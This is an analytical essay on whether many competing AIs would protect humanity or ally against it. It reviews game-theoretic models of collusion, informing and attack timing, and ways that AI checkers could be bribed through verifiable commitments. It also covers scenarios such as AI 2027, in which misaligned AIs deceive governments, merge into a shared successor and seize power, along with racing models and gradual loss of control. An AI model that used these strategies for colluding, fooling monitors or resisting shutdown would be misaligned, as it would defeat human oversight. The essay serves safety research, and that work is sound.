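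Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far behind the defenders could safely be. Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly AI at a rival company could prepare for any particular attack, such as a bioweapon. But he fears that a friendly AI six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI could think of a plan the friendly one had missed, or sabotage its work. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had aligned AI. He considers this unlikely, because he expects the extra work of making AI safe to set a careful company back by more than three months. Davidson replied that a takeover and the defences against it would both take years of physical building, so a six-month lag seemed tolerable.

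Davidson concluded that one developer's success at alignment helps more when several developers compete. Suppose one company out of five knows how to build aligned AI. If the five stay separate, its AI can help everyone else defend themselves against the other four companies' AIs. If the government merges them into a single project, the people with the right method may lose the internal argument, and there will be no aligned AI elsewhere to oppose the result. But if Kokotajlo is right about the six months, the company with the right method would build its AI too late, and the method would help only if it were applied to the strongest AI. He argues that the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be aligned, but that weaker ones may not need to be.

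Surviving an attack also isn't enough to stop a takeover. Kokotajlo points out that France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still lose to an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. Finnveden suggested that governments could buy AI for different military units from different companies, so that no single system would command everything. Kokotajlo thinks they could but won't, because it would slow them down in a race with China. He also thinks that by then they would trust OpenBrain's AI, which would be lobbying them.

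Buterin's argument is probably weakest on timing, because people rarely build defences in advance. Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of chatbot-induced delusions, and why nobody had built it beforehand. Buterin makes a reasonable case that AI could make strong defences affordable, but he gives much less reason to expect governments to pay for sensors, filters and secure hardware before the first disaster.

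### One AI or a large population

If every AI is misaligned, nobody can supply the loyal AI that Buterin's plan needs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a large population would very likely contain some aligned AIs. In their example, each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of an aligned ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. With 10 AIs, there is a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none is aligned. With 50, that chance falls to half a percent. With 100, there is about a 75 percent chance that between 7 and 13 are aligned.

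These figures assume that each AI's alignment is an independent draw. If misalignment were correlated across AIs, there would be fewer independent draws than AIs, and if either all the AIs or none of them were aligned, a large population would be no safer than one AI.

The thought experiment also assumes that a tenth of the AIs can protect humanity. The expected share of aligned AI is 10 percent in both cases, so a large population doesn't put more power on humanity's side on average. It replaces a 10 percent chance of having all the power with near-certainty of having a tenth of it. To see when this is a good trade, let f(s) be the chance that humanity stays safe when aligned AIs hold a share s of all AI power, and suppose that f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Then:

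chance of safety with one AI = 0.1 × f(1) + 0.9 × f(0) = 0.1

chance of safety with very many AIs ≈ f(0.1)

The large population is safer only if a tenth of the power gives humanity a better than one-in-ten chance. A tenth could be plenty if defending is much easier than attacking, but it is useless if the majority can overrule the minority, in which case humanity would have been better off with the single draw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, so their conclusion depends on how large that mass has to be. The aligned tenth of the AIs might also hold less than a tenth of the power, if safety work slows their developers down as Kokotajlo expects.

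They also accept that people could die as bystanders in a long war among AIs, even if many of the AIs were friendly. If such wars are likely enough, the one-time gamble on a single AI might be safer. Their preference for many AIs therefore partly assumes that long wars would be rare.

### Small partners in large alliances

Humans might also get help from AIs that don't care about them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often have influence as members of alliances, and suggest that humanity could too, even if most superintelligences were misaligned. If two AIs each held 45 percent of all power and humans held 10 percent, either AI could get a majority by recruiting the humans, so both would have a reason to make them an offer.

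Humans could also benefit if the AIs' goals conflicted so badly that none could let another win. Whichever AI came closest to victory would be the most urgent problem for all the others, and they would help humans defeat it. They would then do the same to the next AI that took the lead. However, each AI would prefer to leave the fighting to the others, and the AIs might not notice the leader's plan in time to stop it.

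If power is split 60, 30 and 10 percent, the strongest AI has a majority and needs no allies. The humans' share is also likely to shrink. At first they have bargaining power because they own the power stations, chip factories and land that every AI depends on, but they lose it as AIs acquire their own.

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, GideonF suggested that one of three misaligned AIs might help humans defeat the other two in return for 80 percent of the future's resources, since splitting them evenly with the other AIs would give it only a third. Thane Ruthenis replied that humans couldn't enforce such a deal against a superintelligence and couldn't trust any tool it gave them to check its promises.

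Davidson thought that humans might be more credible partners than other AIs. Humans can commit through courts and contracts that they already intend to uphold, while AIs planning a coup show one another that they lie and break laws. He added that some AIs might settle for much less than a large share of the future. Finnveden agreed that humans should try to make deals, but he thought that even if a large and credible offer would prevent a takeover, the chance that humans would make that offer was below 50 percent.

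### Supercapabilities and superpowers

An AI needs allies only if it can't overpower everyone by itself, which depends on what everyone else can do. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described several "cognitive superpowers", including hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that by Bostrom's definition an agent has such a superpower only if it is substantially better at the task than the rest of the world combined. At most one agent can therefore have each superpower at a time.

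Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, uses the term "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. For example, an AI that could find every security hole in today's software within an hour would have a supercapability, but it would have a superpower only if nobody had already used a similar AI to close the holes.

On this basis, Drexler argues that a well-prepared world could live alongside superintelligent AIs that don't share its values. People would first have AI systems invent attacks and defences and test them against each other in simulations that deliberately favour the attacker. They would then build the defences that won by a wide margin, watch for anyone acquiring dangerous equipment, and intervene where necessary. Because this would happen before a hostile AI could interfere, the defenders could use enormous resources.

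The plan requires very capable AI to exist before any hostile superintelligence does. Drexler expects this because he thinks of advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a limited task. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his ideas, calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". On this view, the services could become superhuman before anyone builds a general agent with plans of its own. That order of events looks less likely than it did in 2019, since companies already sell general-purpose AI agents and nobody has built the defences he describes.

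Drexler also allows that wide gaps could open between competitors if private tools steeply accelerated their research. A wide enough gap would give the leader superpowers. His distinction therefore leaves room for a single winner, but it implies that astonishing ability alone would not produce one.

Buterin and Drexler both want strong defences, but they differ about surveillance. Drexler's plan requires enough surveillance to reliably limit what any untrustworthy actor could do. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could take over such a central security system and use it to attack. He would rather make potential victims hard to hurt than hunt down every attacker. Kokotajlo thinks this isn't always possible. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour.

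### Arrangements that make collusion fail

Many AIs are no protection if they all work together against humans. Drexler believes that people can design systems of AIs in which this would be very hard. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which reprints a section of his earlier report, lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
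| **Number of AIs** | Few | Many |
| **If one AI refuses** | The plan can still work | The plan fails |
| **Similarity** | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| **Communication** | Any two AIs can talk freely | Information passes through a few limited channels |
| **Decisions** | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, and hard to observe |
| **Knowledge** | All of them know how things stand | Each lacks important facts about the situation |

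Suppose people want a plan for protecting a power grid. Several AIs propose plans, and other AIs with different training compete to find faults in them. The critics can't talk to the proposers or remember earlier rounds, so they can't return a favour or punish a betrayal. One honest critic may be enough to expose a dangerous plan. If each critic has a 90 percent chance of going along with a deception, the chance that all of them do is 59 percent with five critics and 12 percent with twenty. This assumes that the critics decide independently, which is why they need to differ from one another.

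Drexler's argument concerns AIs that answer questions within a structure people have designed. Rival AIs operating outside such a structure might meet most of the conditions in the table's left-hand column. They could communicate over the internet and interact repeatedly, and many would have similar training. A takeover might also succeed if only some of them took part. The conditions are more useful as advice to designers than as a forecast. AIs much smarter than their designers might still find ways to cooperate that nobody thought to block.

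An AI that informs on the others also helps only if people can tell it is right. In the discussion below Kokotajlo's post, Finnveden said people would probably lose the ability to judge which AIs were misaligned once AI became capable enough. Davidson replied that some evidence would still be easy to understand, such as signs that an AI had tried to copy itself off its developer's computers. He admitted a careful AI might choose only plans that an informer would struggle to explain, but this would at least limit its options.

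### AIs that cannot afford to wait

Some sceptics argue that rivalry would also make misaligned AIs reveal themselves early. In the usual story of a slow takeover, an AI hides its goals for years while it gathers power. But if AIs want incompatible things, each new one threatens those that already exist. Even an updated version of the same model might have slightly different goals, and so threaten the version it replaces. As time passes, an AI gets better at defeating humans, but it also gets more competitors. If all the AIs have equal chances in the fight that follows humanity's defeat, then:

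chance of final victory = P(t) ÷ N(t)

Here P(t) is the AI's chance of defeating humanity if it attacks at time t, and N(t) is the number of comparable AIs at that time, including itself.

Suppose an AI starts with a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity and no competitors. If this chance doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, the AI should wait. After a little over six and a half years, it is certain to defeat humanity, and its chance of final victory has risen to about 7 percent. It should then attack, because each further year of waiting would reduce that chance by a third. If instead its chance of defeating humanity grows by half every year while the number of AIs doubles, its chance of final victory falls from the start, reaching about 0.4 percent after three years. It should then attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail.

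The AIs that improve most slowly therefore have the most reason to attack early, and they are also the easiest to defeat. Each failed attack would give people a reason to tighten security. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar incentive as a danger, because one of two misaligned AIs might confront humans first to gain an advantage over the other, which could start a conflict that draws in the rest.

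Failed attacks are reassuring only if people learn from them. If 100 AIs each made an independent attempt with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 percent. A more patient AI might benefit from a rival's failure if the public alarm slowed the release of new competitors.

Many AIs might also choose not to attempt a takeover when success is so unlikely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that an AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead of its rivals has more reason to defend itself than to attack, because the worst outcome for it is an attack by a stronger AI before its defences are ready. More rivals give it more reason for caution, since each is another opponent to beat and another possible attacker. An AI that cannot defend itself, such as an old model that its developer is about to replace, is more likely to attack early.

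The case for early attacks also assumes that the AIs' goals can't be reconciled. An AI willing to accept part of what it wants could avoid being overtaken more safely by agreeing with its rivals in advance on how to divide the winnings.

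## The view that rival AIs would join forces against humans

A balance of power protects humans only while the AIs in it keep opposing one another. Karnofsky considered this balance as an objection to his scenario of several hundred million copies of human-level AI. He thought it a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI, but not to one in which the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate. He argued that the important comparison is then between the total number and resources of the AIs and those of humans. Suppose ten AIs each hold 8 percent of the world's power and humans hold the other 20 percent. An AI that attacks alone faces opponents with 92 percent. If all ten attack together, they outmatch humans four to one, just as a single AI with 80 percent would.

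Karnofsky expects such AIs to behave like a population before a revolution, mostly avoiding isolated, doomed attacks and waiting until they can band together. He expects a few incidents before then, but doesn't expect people to stop using AI because of them. This contradicts the prediction that rival AIs will attack early for fear of being overtaken. In the comments, Karnofsky said there was no clear answer about whether the AIs would coordinate. But he thought that if developers build them all in very similar ways, the chance that they would find it easier to work with one another than with humans was at least reasonably high.

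*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, one reply to Karnofsky, objects that he leaves out geopolitics. Governments would compete viciously for chips, raw materials and territory, and might see a world dominated by another country's AI as a near-existential threat. But this rivalry protects people only if each AI sides with its own government.

### A bargain between American and Chinese AIs

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the rivalry between governments helps the AIs. By 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence called Agent-5, and its Chinese competitor DeepCent has a weaker system, DeepCent-2. Both are misaligned. DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two AIs want different things, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans.

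Each AI then warns its own country's generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons. The generals put aside their doubts and let AI run more of the armed forces and the factories that supply them. By the end of the year, these factories make a million robots a month. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, whose official purpose is to help both nations flourish. Inspectors watch the Americans replace their chips, but nobody notices that the successor's real goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs. Consensus-1 has no rival AI left when it attacks in 2030.

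Cotra describes a shorter route, in which severely misaligned AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries may cooperate to disempower both governments, even if the systems' goals differ. They wouldn't need a treaty or a successor. Each government would be relying on its own AI to defend it, so the AIs might only have to stop obeying at the same time.

Both accounts have a gap where the AIs make their deal. In *AI 2027*, China's leader is already frightened by evidence of misalignment and has offered large concessions in exchange for a pause. DeepCent-2 could have told him about Agent-5 and asked for something in return.

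### When it pays to betray the other AI

Whether an AI gains by informing depends on the takeover's chance of success and the share of resources it would get from each choice. Suppose two AIs, A and B, plan a takeover with an 80 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, they divide the world's resources equally. If it fails, humans shut both of them down. Either AI can instead inform on the other. If only one does, humans stop the plot, shut down the other AI, and give the informer 10 percent of the world's resources. If both inform, they share the reward. The table shows the percentage of resources that each party can expect on average.

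| | B keeps to the plan | B informs |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the plan** | A 40, B 40, humans 20 | A 0, B 10, humans 90 |
| **A informs** | A 10, B 0, humans 90 | A 5, B 5, humans 90 |

With these numbers, each AI does best by doing whatever the other does. If q is the chance that B keeps to the plan, A's expected payoff is 40q if it keeps to the plan and 10q + 5(1 − q) if it informs. Keeping to the plan is better whenever q is above 1/7, so A might stay silent even if it thinks B will probably betray it.

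Humans can change the numbers. If A is sure of B's silence, informing pays when:

c × r > p × s

Here r is the reward, c is the chance that humans deliver it, p is the chance that the takeover succeeds, and s is A's share if it does. In the example, p × s is 40, so even a fully trusted promise would have to be worth more than 40 percent of the world's resources. If better security cut the chance of a successful takeover to 10 percent, p × s would fall to 5 and the original reward of 10 would be enough. But that reward would again be too small if A thought humans had only a one-in-four chance of delivering it.

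The more AIs join a conspiracy, the smaller the reward needed to make one of them inform. If twenty AIs shared the winnings equally, each could expect only 4 percent, less than the 10 percent an informer would get. This assumes that one informer can stop the plot. An informer would gain nothing by speaking up if the other nineteen could win anyway, or if humans didn't believe it.

Yudkowsky uses the same number of AIs to argue the opposite in *AGI Ruin* (2022). If twenty superintelligences with different goals share the world with humanity, he thinks the obvious outcome is that they cooperate with each other but not with humans. They can cooperate because their goals differ without being directly opposed. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples both lose everything if humans shut them down, so each would rather split the world with the other, or even toss a coin for all of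 it, than be shut down. The coin toss would be no better for them than a joint shutdown only if one AI's gain were exactly the other's loss.

The AIs may also expect to fight each other after a takeover. Suppose A expects B to attack it once humans are defeated, and gives itself a one-in-five chance of winning everything in that fight. The takeover is then worth 0.8 × 20, or 16, to A, still more than humans are offering. So an alliance can last long enough to defeat humanity even if it is certain to break up afterwards.

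### What could hold the alliance together

The AIs still need some reason to expect one another to stay silent. It may be enough that they talk to each other much more than to humans. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) tells a story about a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations, which hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation considers it seriously. But before its next meeting with the tribe, its envoys meet the other nation's envoys many times, and they hint at the tribe's offer to win an unrelated argument. The other nation becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less useful, and then makes a better offer than the tribe could. The two nations make a deal that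 leaves the tribe worse off.

The two nations do better than the tribe, without being loyal to each other, because they understand each other and get more rounds of negotiation in which to protect their interests. Ruthenis compares a reward from humans to a promise of two extra paperclips, made to an AI that is busy discussing how to divide the galaxy. In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-5's predecessor work at about 60 times human speed. AIs that fast could fit in about two months of diplomacy between daily meetings with humans.

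This advantage requires only fast communication, not superintelligence. Humans can still negotiate, but slowly, and they could narrow the gap by using AI negotiators they trust. They can also deny AIs any memory of earlier rounds, as in Drexler's arrangements. In the comments, a reader with a background in software pointed out that many programs already keep no memory of a request once they have answered it. An AI run this way might assess a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building, without any information about who had asked or whether anyone was watching. But an AI that manages an army or a company needs a memory to do its job.

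Another reader disputed the history, saying that colonial powers fought one another constantly and native peoples took sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and their choice of allies probably mattered. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides, and the reader didn't claim that they generally had. In a case closer to the story, European states divided most of Africa among themselves in the late nineteenth century with very little fighting between them. Some weaker peoples seem to have gained time and better terms from rivalry among the stronger powers, but seldom lasting independence.

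Even if the AIs can communicate, one could promise silence and then inform on the other. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could solve this by reading each other's code. Suppose people ask the paperclip AI to check designs made by the staple AI. The staple AI could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can confirm from the code that this commitment is real, it has a strong reason to approve a dangerous design. When both AIs can make and check such commitments, neither has to fear being the only one that keeps to the plan. This leaves only the two outcomes in the table in which they act alike, and both AIs prefer 40 to 5.

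Nobody can check the promises of today's AI by reading its code, because it consists of billions of numbers whose combined meaning researchers only partly understand. Humans couldn't join a deal that depended on such checks, since they could not follow a superintelligence's code well enough to know whether its promises were real, and they have no code of their own to show. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, gives two reasons to doubt that even the AIs would make such a deal without problems: an AI's values may not fit into an explicit formula, and an AI might deceive the others about which code it is running.

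In *trade or merge?* (2008), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, compared AIs to companies that want to cooperate. Companies can trade, which means haggling and enforcing contracts, or merge, which saves those costs but adds the cost of keeping a larger organisation's managers and employees in line. Dai expected merging to suit AIs better. Two AIs would build a third that pursued a weighted average of their goals, then transfer everything they owned to it. Each would have to check the new AI only once, during construction, which seems easier than proving what an existing AI is running. Dai suggested that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton this way.

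The weighted average needs care. Suppose the successor maximises:

U = 0.6 × (number of paperclips) + 0.4 × (number of staples)

If there is enough steel for 100 items of either kind, making only paperclips scores 60, making only staples scores 40, and an even split scores 50. The successor would therefore make no staples, and the staple AI would get nothing in return for what it gave up. It would do better to insist on a fixed share of the steel. The problem also disappears if each goal has diminishing returns. If the formula used the square roots of the two numbers, the successor would make about 69 paperclips and 31 staples. The two AIs have to agree on the form of the bargain as well as the weights.

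Rival AIs that agree to be replaced by a shared successor also have to get through the handover. *AI 2027* describes a possible solution in which the successor replaces both AIs gradually while each side monitors the other. If one side broke the deal when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight the 30 percent of its own computers already bound by the treaty, as well as everything on the other side. Cheating gets harder as the handover goes on, so the early stages are the most dangerous.

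To merge, AIs must be able to give a new AI exactly the goals they choose. Humans can't yet do this, which is why there might be misaligned AIs at all. Ruthenis argues that this would also exclude humans from the merger, because they couldn't write down their own values precisely or check whether the new AI had them. An AI could teach them how, but it would then have to share the gains with one more party. If humans did learn to align a superintelligence, they could use the same method to bind one to a treaty that included them.

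Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), which responds to a hopeful suggestion from Robin Hanson. Hanson had compared humans in a world of far more capable machines to people choosing a country to retire to. He thought humans could live comfortably on their savings if the machines used the same laws to keep the peace with humans as among themselves. Dai argued that AIs that merged wouldn't need laws among themselves, so humans couldn't count on those laws for protection. He added that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a large advantage, the AIs that are easiest for humans to correct wouldn't get it.

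The most speculative way to cooperate requires no communication. Ruthenis illustrates it with two criminals who know each other so well that each can guess the alibi the other will invent. When the police question them separately, their stories match. A third suspect, whom they hardly know, tells a different story and looks like a liar, though the other two meant him no harm. Ruthenis expects superintelligences to resemble the first two criminals, because better reasoners should reason more alike. Each could predict the others by examining its own reasoning. If an AI decided to betray the rest, it would know that they had decided the same and that all of them would lose.

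Humans couldn't take part, because they don't reason as the AIs do and couldn't predict what the AIs would decide. But the AIs would have to be extremely similar for this kind of cooperation to work. Two excellent chess players can agree about a position and still choose different moves. Small differences would matter most if humans offered an AI more for informing on the others than it would get from the takeover. An AI that reasoned slightly differently could then expect the others to stay silent, inform on them, and collect the reward. Copies of a single model come closest to being similar enough, though experiments on how current models treat one another test much simpler kinds of cooperation.

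### Why the AIs might fail to agree

Some researchers think people have accepted the idea of AI collusion too readily. Christiano discussed it in the 2015 Arbital essay *On heterogeneous objectives* because worries about collusion had led people to dismiss otherwise promising ways of controlling AI. AIs, like states, can fail to reach an agreement even when they have a lot to gain from one.

One obstacle is that several deals may each be better than no deal, and the AIs have to settle on the same one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* illustrates this with the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two people would rather go to a concert together than separately, but one prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky. Suppose two AIs have to choose between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, and get nothing if they choose differently. If they choose simultaneously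 without consulting each other, and neither is known to be more stubborn, the standard solution is for each to choose its preferred deal with 60 percent probability. They then choose the same deal only 48 percent of the time.

AIs that could talk might settle a disagreement by tossing a coin. But talking also lets each AI exaggerate its strength or its willingness to walk away, and disputes over such claims are one reason states go to war. AIs may also find it harder than people do to punish a cheat, because an AI could have copies in many countries, while a person who breaks a contract has a body and usually an address. AIs won't suddenly become perfect negotiators either. Today's AIs can't merge at all, and the first ones able to threaten humanity might still be bad at merging.

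Rival AIs might, however, be able to form an alliance without much trust. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development. A copy of OpenBrain's misaligned Agent-4 ends up at DeepCent, whose own AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned. Each AI would prefer to cooperate only until it could win alone, and then turn on the other. To prevent this, they mix hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs throughout DeepCent's work so that neither can seize power by itself. Neither has to prove anything about its code, but the arrangement works only while each remains useful to the other.

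The third main AI in the scenario, Elara-3, is aligned and does inform on Agent-4. The White House orders the two AIs to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against humans, but Agent-4 casts enough doubt on the evidence that human scientists find the results ambiguous. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway. Other governments suspect an American trick, and more than a dozen begin to use Agent-4 themselves.

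Agent-4 and its Chinese ally (now called Deep-2) still put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 percent, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. They offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone, Deep-2 gets half of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The misaligned AIs would probably lose a war, but they get three-quarters because Elara-3 and the humans behind it are far more anxious to avoid one. The three AIs then design a new AI to enforce the agreement.

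Humans get a place in this bargain because an AI loyal to some of them can negotiate on their behalf and check the terms. The American government knows what it is accepting, but China's leaders hear only about a public arms-control treaty and eventually lose power because their AI has betrayed them. Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenario, found its events a little too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises.

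### An alliance of partly aligned AIs

Elara-3 illustrates an argument a reader made against Ruthenis. The reader argued that misaligned AIs with random goals are also misaligned with one another, so their only common interest is avoiding defeat. AIs that are partly aligned with humans already share some concern for what humans want. They could form a natural alliance around this, and the misaligned AIs would have to form another in response. The reader compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War, and thought Germany and Japan would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won. Ruthenis conceded that this argument was stronger than the one the post was written to refute.

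If this is right, better cooperation among AIs could help humans. AIs that could read one another's code could find out which of their rivals cared about people, and the partly aligned AIs could trust one another more easily than their opponents could. Their faults might also cancel out. For example, two AIs might both want to keep humans alive, but one might want to remove their capacity for pleasure and the other to greatly increase it. A natural compromise would be to keep humans alive and leave that capacity unchanged. This works only if the faults differ. If their misalignment is correlated, every member of the alliance might want to change people in the same way.

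The wartime comparison is also imperfect. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship that had signed a pact with Germany in 1939, yet it did most of the land fighting against Germany. Countries joined the Allies because of a common enemy as well as common values. That is partly encouraging, since it suggests that a misaligned AI might fight on the human side if other AIs threatened it. But it would then have its own demands about the peace settlement, as the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe.

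The partly aligned AIs would also have to win. AI Futures Project expects them to benefit from human support, which gives Elara-3 most of America's computers, and from having a true account, which is easier to defend than a false one. They would be at a disadvantage if they had to ask permission for important decisions or refused to break laws. Their opponents could act immediately and use whichever weapons are hardest to defend against. In the scenario, the misaligned AIs would have succeeded with more time before Elara-3 overtook them.

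A partially aligned AI might not want to leave humans in charge. It could want people to be safe and comfortable and still think that it would run the world better than they do. If an alliance of such AIs won, humanity would probably survive, but the victory would still be a takeover if the AIs kept the important decisions for themselves against people's wishes.

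## The view that competition itself costs humans control

Some writers think competition could cause humans to lose control in a world with many AIs, even if no AI pulled ahead and none of them conspired. They argue that developers neglect safety to keep up with one another, companies and governments hand decisions to AI because their rivals do, and people may die in fights between AIs that don't target them. If they are right, adding competitors usually increases the danger, and a balance of power among AIs gives humans little protection.

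### How racing lowers safety

Safety work takes time that a developer could spend getting ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this trade-off into a small mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a number that the model draws at random from between 0 and μ.
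- μ is the highest possible capability. The larger it is, the more the race depends on skill and the less on taking risks.
- s is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, where s is its level of safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own level of safety and the losers' precautions have no effect.

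Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1-in-n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when:

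s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a team in a crowded race will probably lose anyway and so risks less by being careless. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

Information makes the danger worse. With the same μ and e, the chances of disaster are:

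| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

When teams can see one another's capabilities, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, which is very little in a close race.

Less hostility lowers the chance of disaster in every case. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), the chance falls to zero when no team's capability is known, to 42 percent when every team's is, and to 56 percent when each team knows only its own.

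Extra teams can even make the race safer. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, and in a large field the winner is rarely one of them. If capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 5, with e still at 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

These percentages depend on strong assumptions, such as that full precautions remove all risk and that the first powerful AI determines the outcome. The model also assumes that every gain in safety reduces speed, although customers may prefer a safer product. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real projects were close to the case of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies can now test one another's released models, which moves them towards the more dangerous cases.

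A race can also harm safety in ways that the model leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race discourages rivals from sharing what they learn about safety and encourages secrecy that makes public debate harder. Even well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody.

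Whether states have to race depends on what they expect to gain. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates the case for racing with a game in which a country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither country races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the other does. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think this overrates the prize. An AI that could defeat a rival superpower could also overpower the state that built it, and the rival might attack before the AI was finished. If these dangers reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to less than 3, the payoff when both hold back, each country does best to hold back as long as the other does. It will race only if it expects the other to race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence,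 but they worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

### Would a single project be safer?

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging competing teams to merge. In their model, a team with no rivals would have no reason to take any risk.

One objection is that a single project could bring tyranny. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI powerful enough to dominate other countries would give whoever controlled it the same power at home, and that democratic checks probably could not restrain that power. If the project also had to be quick and secret, the public would have no say in it. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly, which its supporters see as a defence against foreign dictators, could empower dictators inside the United States.

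A single project might also make a mistake that nobody could undo. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes humanity's resilience so far to its many separate parts, which haven't all failed in the same way at once. Davidson warned that with only one project, there would be no aligned AI elsewhere to contain a failure.

The strength of both objections depends on whether the first powerful AI would be decisive. If it would be, a race between several projects still ends with one winner, which has the same unchecked power as a single project would and has probably been less careful. If it wouldn't be, the case for keeping projects separate is stronger, because other projects could contain a failure. But the racing model also applies less in that case, because projects have less reason to cut corners to finish first.

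### Losing control through many small decisions

Some danger would remain even if developers were careful, because the companies and governments that use AI compete too. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways humans could lose control of a world full of useful AI.

In the first, AI gets very good at pursuing whatever people can easily measure. For example, reported crimes are easier to count than actual ones. A police force that relied on AI to lower the reported number might end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. Companies would profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would grow richer on paper, while their advisers fooled them into thinking their money was affecting the world.

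For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complex to correct without more AI, which would have its own measurable targets. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Since many people really would be getting richer, people might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

The second way involves AIs that scheme for influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce them, but he thinks they would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to AIs that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Some accidents would happen, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing. But if people handled the small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that convinced them to commit to a real solution.

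Christiano fears that this could end in a "correlated automation failure", in which a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail. These failures disrupt the world further, so other systems face conditions unlike those in their training and fail too. Once people can no longer recover, the influence-seeking AIs have no reason to keep behaving well, and they try to secure power in the aftermath. They don't need a secret agreement to act at the same time, because the same crisis changes all their incentives. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

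In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story in which humans lose control and no particular AI or person is responsible. Companies begin to use software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because people are too slow, forming a "production web" that needs no human workers. They sell goods so cheaply that nobody can show in court that they harm consumers. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them quiet. By the time everyone sees the danger, people depend on these companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

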